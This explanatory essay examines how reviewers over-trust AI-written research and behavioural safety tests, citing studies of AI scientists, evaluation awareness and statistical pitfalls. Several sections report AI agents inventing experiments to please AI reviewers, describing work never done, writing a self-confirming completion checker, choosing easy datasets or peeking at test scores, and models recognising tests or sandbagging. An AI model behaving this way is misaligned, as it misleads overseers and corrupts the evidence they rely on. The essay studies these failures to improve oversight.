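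The raters did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. This kept them from simply following its reasoning, but it also meant they judged whether a statement was true, not whether Kosmos's evidence and reasoning justified it. An interpretation that was correct by luck could count as supported. A rater could also mark a reasonable statement as refuted after analysing the data differently from Kosmos, since experts who analyse the same data often disagree.

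One of Kosmos's own case studies shows how a wrong step can follow a correct analysis. Researchers cooled mice by activating certain brain cells, which protected the animals' brains from injury, and measured the levels of many chemicals in the brain. Kosmos reproduced the original team's main results almost exactly from these data. Both analyses pointed to cells recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos then tried to rule out the possibility that the cells were making new building blocks from scratch. It looked for a correlation between the finished products and the raw materials, found no strong one, and concluded that recycling was the better explanation.

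Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't show how fast cells were making each chemical. The measurements gave only the amount present at one moment, and you can't tell how fast water is flowing through a bath from its level. A reviewer could confirm every correlation without noticing that nobody had measured the rate. Every statement in a Kosmos report links to its code or source. These links make the correlations easy to find but don't show whether the correlations answer the question.

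The developers took an interpretive step of their own when they estimated how much work Kosmos does. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, this comes to about 707 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. That is the time a person would need to do the same activities, which may differ from the time needed to make the same discoveries, since a good scientist might read 50 well-chosen papers instead. Academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated the time more directly, at about six months on average, but there were only seven estimates and they varied widely.

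### Testing Kosmos against random genes

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), by two researchers outside the company, audited three hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells and patients respond to radiation. It compared each one with a null model, a simulation of the results to expect if the genes Kosmos named were no different from any others. To build the null models, the researchers ran the same analysis on thousands of randomly chosen genes.

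One hypothesis from Kosmos was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control the response to DNA damage. In the four cell lines with complete data, the correlation was weak and ran in the opposite direction (−0.40). About 76% of random sets of five genes produced a correlation at least that strong. The auditors counted the hypothesis as false, though four cell lines are too few to give strong evidence for or against it.

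The second hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, control how strongly breast cancer cells respond. The correlation for OGT was 0.23, and a third of random genes did at least as well. For CDO1 it was 0.70, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. The auditors called this a success.

In the third case, Kosmos had proposed that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. In data from 248 patients, higher scores did go with more recurrence, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.007. A reviewer who reran that test would have confirmed the result. But 37% of random sets of 12 genes had an effect at least as large. Kosmos's set did rank patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets. The auditors therefore called the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. The significance test was a test of whether these genes predict recurrence at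 all, but Kosmos had claimed that this particular combination was special.

Even the successful result needs careful interpretation, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos. If Kosmos picked CDO1 partly because its correlation in those data was high, then CDO1 was bound to look unusual beside random genes, and only new data could test the hypothesis properly. Kosmos had also proposed that CDO1 helps to control the response, but Nusrat and Nusrat tested only whether the two are correlated. To test for control, researchers would have to change the gene's activity in cells and see whether the cells' response to radiation changes.

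### Two AI-written papers and their expert reviewers

An expert can judge a short statement on its own, but the quality of a research paper also depends on what its author chose to test and when they stopped. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) evaluates whole papers with a method it calls shadow evaluation. An AI agent writes its own paper on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the original authors review it. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

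The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing credit and full internet access. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The engineering was better than the team's collaborators had expected, as nearly all of them had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

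The team also read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make a conclusion more attractive. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The lower-scoring paper was about AI models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given, and the task was to build an alarm that detects this from the model's internal workings. The agent tried several internal signals, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this step from a few signals to all signals "a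 huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. He also criticised the experiments and asked for more tests on datasets with real changes instead of artificial ones. But he agreed, from his own experience, that the signals the agent had tried don't work.

The other paper examined whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait by counting words from a fixed list. David Africa, the reviewer, objected that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything else about it has changed. He also noted that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits, and that the findings did not hold when the agent added five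 more.

The agents had access to AI reviewers, which were language models instructed to assess a paper as a conference referee would. The reviewers found many of the same flaws.

| The flaw | The original authors | The agents' AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few failed signals became "no signal works" | "a huge leap" | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| Hand-picked traits | No principled reason for choosing them | "the friendliest possible case" |
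| Word lists as a measure of traits | "a weak and potentially circular measure" | How would a word list distinguish verbosity from topic? |
| Harmless training text, then no harmful behaviour | Small training sets with little justification | "close to definitional" |

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. In the last row, the agent tested whether training on particular styles would have a similar effect. It trained models on benign styles and saw no harmful actions. The AI reviewer objected that such a test was almost certain to give that result.

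The AI reviewers had noticed the "proof by example" leap, but the paper still contained it. Kirgis and colleagues say this happened because the agents gave similar weight to every criticism, although the reviews listed the most damaging problems beside many minor ones. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have designed a better experiment. The AI reviewers were also too mild, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. They never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews. That is weak evidence of good judgment, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record, and the study included no good AI-written paper to test them on.

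Two papers are too few to establish how often agents make such leaps. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, and had co-authored the evaluation. Some of the researchers who designed the evaluation acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The instructions may also have encouraged the leap. The agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed to answer the question, and a sweeping negative conclusion was one way to turn failed experiments into a paper.

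The team repeated the question about prediction alarms with a second agent, which used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software. The second agent found a dataset with real changes, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it made no new contribution. This is decent evidence that the first agent's software wasn't the main problem, though the team repeated only one of the two questions.

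### Newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up studies and the conditions a good paper on each would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, and none of the 135 papers met every condition.

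The standard was strict because a paper failed if it missed a single condition, but many of the failures were serious. Integrity problems were enough to fail 114 papers, most often because the paper didn't match its code (90 papers), its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85) or it described work the agent never completed (68). Local checks can catch all three kinds of problem. Misleading comparisons or conclusions appeared in only 21 papers, none of them by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

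That suggests real progress, at least on the crudest errors of interpretation, but the same three models still did poorly on explanation. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had the best scores overall, gave an inadequate analysis or explanation in 8 of its 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra also graded every paper, including its own, so its lead may be partly an artefact of the grading.

The two studies seem to disagree about Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in the two papers it wrote for them, while all 15 of its papers in the other study failed the integrity check, nine of them for describing work it had not completed. This may be partly because Kirgis's team had told the main agent to double-check its subagents. They were also looking for data that an agent had hidden or distorted to improve its conclusion. A careless mismatch between a paper and its code would not count as that,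 but it would fail the other study's stricter check. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since Kirgis's team had only two of the model's papers.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. One agent planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included the variants at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected experiments from that same program. The checker reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, and the agent concluded that none were missing, although four from the original plan had never run.

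### What caveats do and don't repair

Adding a caveat takes an AI writer much less work than running a better experiment, and AI reviewers may encourage the easier option. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. Models told to address a reviewer's likely concerns added qualifications, and AI reviewers scored these revisions higher than versions the same model had only polished. When another model deleted just the qualifications, the soundness scores fell by about 1.1 points out of 10.

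Two doctoral students checked 60 of the qualifications against the full papers, and both judged the same 36 redundant. A typical redundant qualification repeated a limit already stated in the paper. An AI reviewer that gives higher scores for such sentences isn't measuring whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But deleting them also shortened the text, so part of the drop in scores may have come from lost content.

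The Jr. AI Scientist project had a more serious version of this problem. When an AI reviewer complained about too few follow-up experiments, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The reviewer saw only the paper, so it couldn't compare it with the experiments. Better instructions and clearer summaries of the real results reduced the inventions but didn't eliminate them. Miyai and colleagues also found that some of the highest-scoring drafts contained more false numbers and claims than the drafts they chose to release.

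Their system's interpretations were unreliable even where its results were real. It described patterns that the figures did not show. When a table showed its method doing better, it gave a plausible reason for the improvement without evidence. The system worked by changing code until the score rose, so it never tested why a change helped. Newer models may well read figures better than the 2025 models it used, but a system that searches only for higher scores will still lack evidence for its explanations.

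### People make the same leaps

Researchers were over-interpreting their results long before AI systems wrote papers. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results warrant. In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2010), Boutron and colleagues examined trials that showed no statistically significant benefit on their main outcome, and found spin in many of the abstracts. An author might, for example, emphasise a favourable result in one subgroup of patients, which can mislead readers even when every number in the abstract is correct. Boutron and colleagues later showed clinicians abstracts with or without spin, and those who read the spun versions rated the treatment as more beneficial.

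The 20 papers in Liao and colleagues' study all appeared before the release of ChatGPT, so their overstatements were the authors' own. When asked to address a reviewer's concerns, GPT-6 Astra sometimes withdrew the authors' claims entirely. The two students judged 58 claims, most of which the model appeared to have withdrawn. Both found 28 of its changes justified and 10 unnecessary. In one justified case, the authors had explained a result without separating input length from other differences between their datasets. They had inferred a cause from a correlation, and the claim had passed peer review. Since the students looked mainly at claims the model had picked out, their figures don't measure how common overstatement is, but they do show that a model can spot some of it from a single paragraph.

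Safety researchers can also read too much into evidence, including evidence of danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the ape researchers believed their animals were forming sentences, but critics later argued that the apes were largely copying their teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming, such as relying on striking anecdotes, describing models in terms of human motives, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

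An anecdote is weak evidence about what a model tends to do. If a model deceives its operators once, in a scenario that researchers designed to provoke deception, we learn little about how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether it has a lasting goal of its own. But one well-documented case can be good evidence that a model is able to deceive, and that is enough for some safety decisions. An operator deciding whether to give the model unsupervised access to important systems has reason to care about the ability, even if nobody knows how often the model would use it.

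## Unstated assumptions and unreported choices

A reader can spot some bad steps in interpretation from the paper alone, as Viet Nguyen did when an agent concluded from a few failed signals that all signals would fail. Other steps depend on assumptions or choices that the paper doesn't mention.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Philosophers discuss the role of assumptions as the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis H hardly ever predicts an observation O by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions A, for example that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. A researcher can therefore derive "if H and A, then O".

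If O doesn't happen, at least one of H and A is false, but the failed prediction doesn't show which. If O does happen, it supports H only as far as A is credible. If A were false, H would have given no reason to expect O, so observing O would provide little evidence about H.

Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century. They had calculated the orbit of Uranus from Newton's theory of gravity (H), assuming that no unknown planet was pulling on it (A), but Uranus strayed from that orbit. Urbain Le Verrier blamed A and worked out where the unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, and Le Verrier again blamed A, proposing an unseen body close to the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the deviation with a new theory of gravity, which meant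 that this time H was at fault.

Duhem made his version of the argument in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He held that a physicist can never test one hypothesis in isolation, because even reading an instrument relies on theory. One of his examples was Newton's view that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. According to Duhem, this showed that something in the system of particle optics was wrong, but not whether the error was the idea that light consists of particles. Physicists had to use what he called good sense to decide what to give up.

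In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. His claim is only about what a person could maintain without contradiction. In that sense, a company could go on calling its model harmless after any incident by blaming the logs, the operators or the definition of harm, though most of these explanations would be unreasonable.

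The main reply is that researchers can often test the auxiliaries separately. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued along these lines in 1960, and added that nobody had shown that a suitable replacement for A always exists. Astronomers could test Le Verrier's assumption about Uranus with a telescope. Defenders of Duhem can rightly answer that this test needs auxiliaries of its own, such as that the telescope works, but people had far better evidence for telescopes than for the unknown planet. The reply is therefore a good one wherever somebody can carry out the separate test, but it doesn't help when nobody has noticed the assumption.

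### The assumption behind a behavioural safety test

The invented company wants to use its 500 simulated jobs to reject the hypothesis that the model misuses passwords at work. That hypothesis predicts misuse in the simulation only under the auxiliary assumption that the model acts the same when nobody is testing it. When no misuse appears, the company concludes that the hypothesis is false. But the logs would look the same if the assumption were false instead and the model behaved well only in tests.

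In the earlier calculation, a bad model had a 1% chance of passing, and a pass lowered the chance that the model was bad from 10% to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a bad model would recognise the tests and behave well for that reason alone. Its chance of passing becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. The chance that a model that passes is bad is then 0.1 × 0.109 / (0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9), or about 1.2%, which is more than ten times higher than before. If the chance of recognition is 50%, it rises to about 5.3%. More tests that the model could recognise would hardly help, since in the 10% case the chance that the model is bad can't fall below 1.1% however many it passes.

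### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model was asked up to five questions, such as whether somebody would use the output or score it. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

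The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, and the newest model tested did best in each of the three commercial families (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

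This is good evidence that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it, as Li and colleagues make clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that questions asked afterwards don't reveal whether a model recognised the test while answering. The measurement also depends on models answering the questions honestly, an assumption nobody has tested.

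The study also shows how an unstated assumption can affect measurements of evaluation awareness. Researchers had mixed real conversations written by different models, in effect assuming that it didn't matter which model wrote them. Li and colleagues tested this by having six models judge conversations written by all six. Every judge rated the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations the most realistic, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues thus put the reply to Duhem into practice by testing an auxiliary assumption separately and then partly correcting for it.

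The table gives four hypothetical results, all correctly recorded, and shows how the conclusion drawn from each would be affected if the model behaved differently in tests.

| Result | Conclusion | If the model acts differently in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never used the password in 500 jobs | It leaves passwords alone at work | Unsupported |
| It used the password in 3 of 500 jobs | It would do the same at work | Unsupported, though it is clearly able to |
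| It failed to write a working cyberattack | It is unable to write one | Unsupported |
| It solved 80% of a set of hard problems | It is able to solve such problems | Still supported, unless it cheated |

In the second row, a model might take the password because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences, so the assumption can make a model look worse as well as better. In the third row, the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

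A natural fix is to tell the model that it is in real use, much as the company's fourth experiment told its model that nobody was recording it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this in their instructions still put the probability that they were being tested at between 15% and 55%. The researchers also state their own assumption that a scheming model always acts on its recognition of a test, which a cautious schemer might not do.

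Some evaluators now limit their conclusions for this reason. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment and gave the model's evaluation awareness as one reason. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. For the 500 jobs, the claim could be "the model left the password alone in jobs that it could probably recognise as tests".

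### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on this question mixed. Some reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and researchers can insert or delete remarks such as "this looks like a test". Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that doing so had little effect on the answers of models whose weights are public. Aranguri and Bloom found that in one such model, Kimi K2.5, awareness expressed this way increased refusals on a safety benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that similar edits changed how often models acted covertly in work by Schoen and colleagues.

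Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning that they were being tested. This result is perhaps the most awkward for reviewers, because a search of the written reasoning for signs of awareness would have found none.

Together, these findings make it unreasonable to assume either that a model behaves the same in tests as outside them or that its good behaviour in tests is worthless as evidence. The size of the difference seems to vary between models and situations, so evaluators need to measure it for the model they are testing.

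OpenAI researchers tried something close to this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release. Signs of evaluation awareness were about as rare in the simulated replies as in real traffic, and far rarer than in traditional tests.

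Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the score used in training). The researchers predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The forecasts therefore also depended on the auxiliary assumption that the two environments match.

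The forecasts were also no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Many rates had barely changed, though the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a decent way to test the assumption for common faults in ordinary conversations, but a much weaker one for a rare, deliberate act that a model would attempt only in an unusual situation.

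### Twenty analyses and one result

Researchers can leave out what they did as well as what they assumed about the world. Readers usually see only one of the analyses a team ran, and often don't know which benchmarks it considered or which runs it dropped.

Suppose a team wants to show that a new training method makes a model more honest, but the method actually has no effect. The team compares the trained and untrained models on 20 independent sets of questions. It uses the conventional 5% threshold, so each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck. The chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Suppose the geography questions give p = 0.03, and the team writes a paper about honesty in geography without mentioning the other 19 sets.

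A reviewer who reruns the code on the same data will reproduce p = 0.03 exactly, but the conclusion will still be unsupported. On new geography questions, the method would again have only a 5% chance of producing a significant result.

If the paper had mentioned all 20 comparisons, the reader could have corrected for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here it gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive down to just under 5%, and p = 0.03 no longer counts as significant. Without a correction, the chance of a false positive is usually lower than 64% because analyses of the same data tend to overlap, but it is normally still above 5%.

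Leaving out runs has a similar effect on scores. Suppose a method's score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. If the paper reports only that run, and the team releases the code with that run's random seed, everyone who repeats it will get the same inflated score.

None of this requires dishonesty. In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained that even a researcher who runs a single analysis and honestly reports it can have the same problem, if she would have chosen a different analysis had the data looked different. Five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to exclude extreme values, allow 32 possible analyses.

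### The same data in many hands

Many-analyst studies roughly measure how much these choices matter. The organisers give the same data and question to several teams that work independently, then compare their answers. Teams can agree on the estimate (the size of the effect) or on the conclusion (whether there is an effect at all).

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and the other nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of additional variables, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise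 nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the project and argued that the question was worded ambiguously, so different teams were estimating different things. If they are right, some of the spread came from the question itself, much as with the misstated Erdős problems, where people correctly answered a question that nobody had stated precisely.

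Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a larger study in 2020, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. Seventy teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and tested nine hypotheses about which regions would be active. No two teams used the same procedure. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant effect. For three others, only about 6% did, so the teams largely agreed on those too. For the remaining five, 21% to 37% did.

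In this case the teams' maps of brain activity agreed better than their conclusions. Teams with closely matching maps could still give opposite answers, because each team had to decide where a region ends and how strong the activity must be to count as a yes.

The newest large project, which covers many studies instead of one, shows the opposite pattern. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 randomly sampled studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five people independently reanalysed the original data for every claim, and peers assessed whether their statistics were appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate, and 57% came within 0.2. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2%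 found the opposite effect.

I think the 74% is moderately reassuring for a reader with only one paper to go on, since an independent analyst would probably have agreed with that paper and would very rarely have found the opposite. But the figure is an average, so it may combine claims that every analyst agreed with and claims that hardly any did. When analysts disagreed with the original, they nearly always found less. One likely reason is that journals prefer positive findings, while the reanalysts had no incentive to produce them.

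### When the analysts are AI agents

AI agents can run a many-analyst study in an afternoon. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each agent received a hypothesis and a dataset and had up to an hour to clean the data, choose variables and a statistical model, and state whether the hypothesis was supported. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, the agents' estimates and conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams, and an AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports methodologically sound. Even among the sound analyses, the conclusions varied with the language model and the persona the researchers had given it.

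The researchers also tried to list every decision the agents had made. About a third of the 1,120 decisions they recovered didn't fit their scheme of known types, and in one example such a decision changed the conclusion. A reader who asked only about the usual choices would have missed that decision.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) made prior beliefs explicit by instructing agents to hold opposing ones. The agents often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Someone who wants a particular answer could therefore get it by choosing which beliefs to give the agent, and each step of the analysis might still pass inspection.

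Easy-to-run analyses can also be part of the solution, because a team that can easily run 20 analyses can publish all 20. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between runs with identical settings. It recommends running the same task many times and using models from at least two providers. Its evidence comes from a single task and dataset, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

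### Choices that AI scientists leave out of their papers

When an AI system does a whole research project, even the person submitting the paper may not know what choices the system made. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) studied two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. The systems had to work out the hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Because the researchers controlled the data, they knew what an honest project should look like.

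They first offered each system 20 datasets and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in over 80% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly among the difficulty levels, but when the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset, the share of easy datasets among its choices rose from 18% to 47%. A reader could not detect either pattern from a paper that reports good results on four datasets.

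In another experiment, the researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a legitimate method should score at most about 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The experiment was designed to catch training on the test data, but the system had instead used only part of the data or generated its own. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention this.

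The last experiment tested how each system selects the best of five candidate projects. The researchers swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Researchers normally keep test data aside until the end because a score used to pick the winner tends to overstate its quality, as happens when someone reports only the best of ten runs.

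Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect such flaws when given written rules for each kind. Half of the projects it examined were clean, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time with the logs and code as well. These figures replace the 51.4% and 74.0% in an earlier preprint, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025).

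The large improvement supports the researchers' recommendation that journals require full records for AI-generated research. But we can't tell from it how well human referees would do, and the researchers planted some of the flaws themselves. With full records, the auditor in the preprint caught 78% of flawed projects but also flagged 30% of clean ones. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of its flags would be correct.

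### What complete records leave out

A log covers only the run that produced it. If somebody has an AI system repeat a project 20 times and submits the best paper with its complete log, an auditor can verify every line and still not know about the other 19 runs. To learn about them, the auditor would need a record of all the runs, started before the first one.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, gives readers part of that record. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about their forecasts, so readers know that they predicted the forecasts would be better than assuming no change and found no support for this. They also disclose that they updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the real rates to be predicted.

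Luo and colleagues point out that information from a test can leak into a study through decisions made before the project began, about how to build a system or which benchmark to use. If a developer has spent a year adjusting a system until it does well on a benchmark, the log of its next run on that benchmark will show no sign of this.

Full records also omit the researchers' assumptions. Luo's team expect their findings to apply beyond coloured shapes, because systems under pressure to produce good results can take the same shortcuts in other tasks. That is plausible, but nobody could confirm it from the logs of the shapes task.

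## Combining many results into one conclusion

A reader who knew every assumption and choice behind ten studies would still have to work out what they establish together. Errors add up differently depending on how the conclusion uses the results. In a chain, such as a proof, the conclusion depends on every step being correct. With parallel evidence, such as the invented company's ten experiments, each result supports the conclusion separately. Most safety assessments contain both chains and parallel evidence.

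### Chains

If a conclusion needs n steps, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is p^n. In the earlier example, 100 steps at 99% each had only about a 37% chance of all being correct. To be 90% sure of all 100, a reviewer would have to be about 99.9% sure of each.

That formula requires the errors to be independent, but a cruder one called the union bound doesn't. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts every case with an error at least once and cases with two errors twice. Ten steps with a 1% risk each therefore have at most a 10% chance of containing an error, however the steps are related. For 100 such steps, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer useful to the reviewer.

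A chain is more likely to be entirely correct if errors tend to occur together. If ten steps are each correct 99% of the time, all ten are correct 90% of the time when their errors never overlap and 99% of the time when their errors always occur together. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that errors are independent will usually be a little too pessimistic about a chain, but too optimistic about parallel evidence, often by a lot.

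Chains are common in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which several independent claims all had to be true. It conjectures that people would find it very hard to become confident enough in the individual claims, especially those about uncertain future events, and that assessing a whole argument would be harder still. This judgement concerns the structure of one argument, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any long chain.

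### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every statement in her book, yet writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Her beliefs about the statements and her admission in the preface can't all be true, but both attitudes seem reasonable. If the book has 300 statements, she is 99.5% sure of each, and errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is about 22%.

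The puzzle comes from the attractive principle that anyone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B should also believe "A and B". If the author applies it 299 times, she has to believe the whole book. Many philosophers give up the principle for beliefs that are less than certain. If believing something means being at least 99% sure of it, two beliefs can each meet that threshold while their combination, at about 98%, does not. Others keep the principle and deny that she should fully believe each statement. Both groups can agree on the probabilities, which are what a reviewer needs.

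A reviewer can approve each of 300 results and still reasonably doubt that all 300 are right. How much this matters depends on which results the conclusion needs. A wrong date in a history book rarely undermines its thesis, while a wrong step in a chain of reasoning can leave the conclusion unsupported.

### Ten favourable studies

Parallel evidence seems safer because the conclusion doesn't depend on any single result. Suppose each of ten studies has a 90% chance of a favourable result if a model is safe and a 30% chance if it is unsafe. A favourable result is then three times as likely from a safe model, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If the studies are independent once we know whether the model is safe, the ratios multiply, and ten favourable results give a combined ratio of 3^10, or about 59,000. A reader who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about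 0.002%.

Now suppose all ten studies share an assumption, for instance that the model can't tell tests from real use. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, whether or not the model is safe. If it is false, an unsafe model has the same 90% chance of a favourable result in every study as a safe one. The chance that an unsafe model gets ten favourable results is then

0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5%.

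For a safe model, the chance is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 10, so if safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model is unsafe is now about 9%.

| Favourable studies | Ratio if independent | Chance the model is unsafe | Ratio with the shared assumption | Chance the model is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 29% |
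| 2 | 9 | 10% | 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6% | 7.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.4% | 9.6 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.002% | 10.0 | 9.1% |

The assumption makes little difference with one study but accounts for nearly all the remaining risk with ten. If q is the chance that the assumption is false, the ratio after n favourable studies is 1/((1 − q)/3^n + q). The first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the ratio can never exceed 1/q. The earlier calculation about models that recognise tests had a floor of 1.1% for the same reason.

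An eleventh study that relied on the same assumption would add practically nothing. But if a study tested the assumption itself and lowered the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the ratio would rise to about 100, and the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to about 1%.

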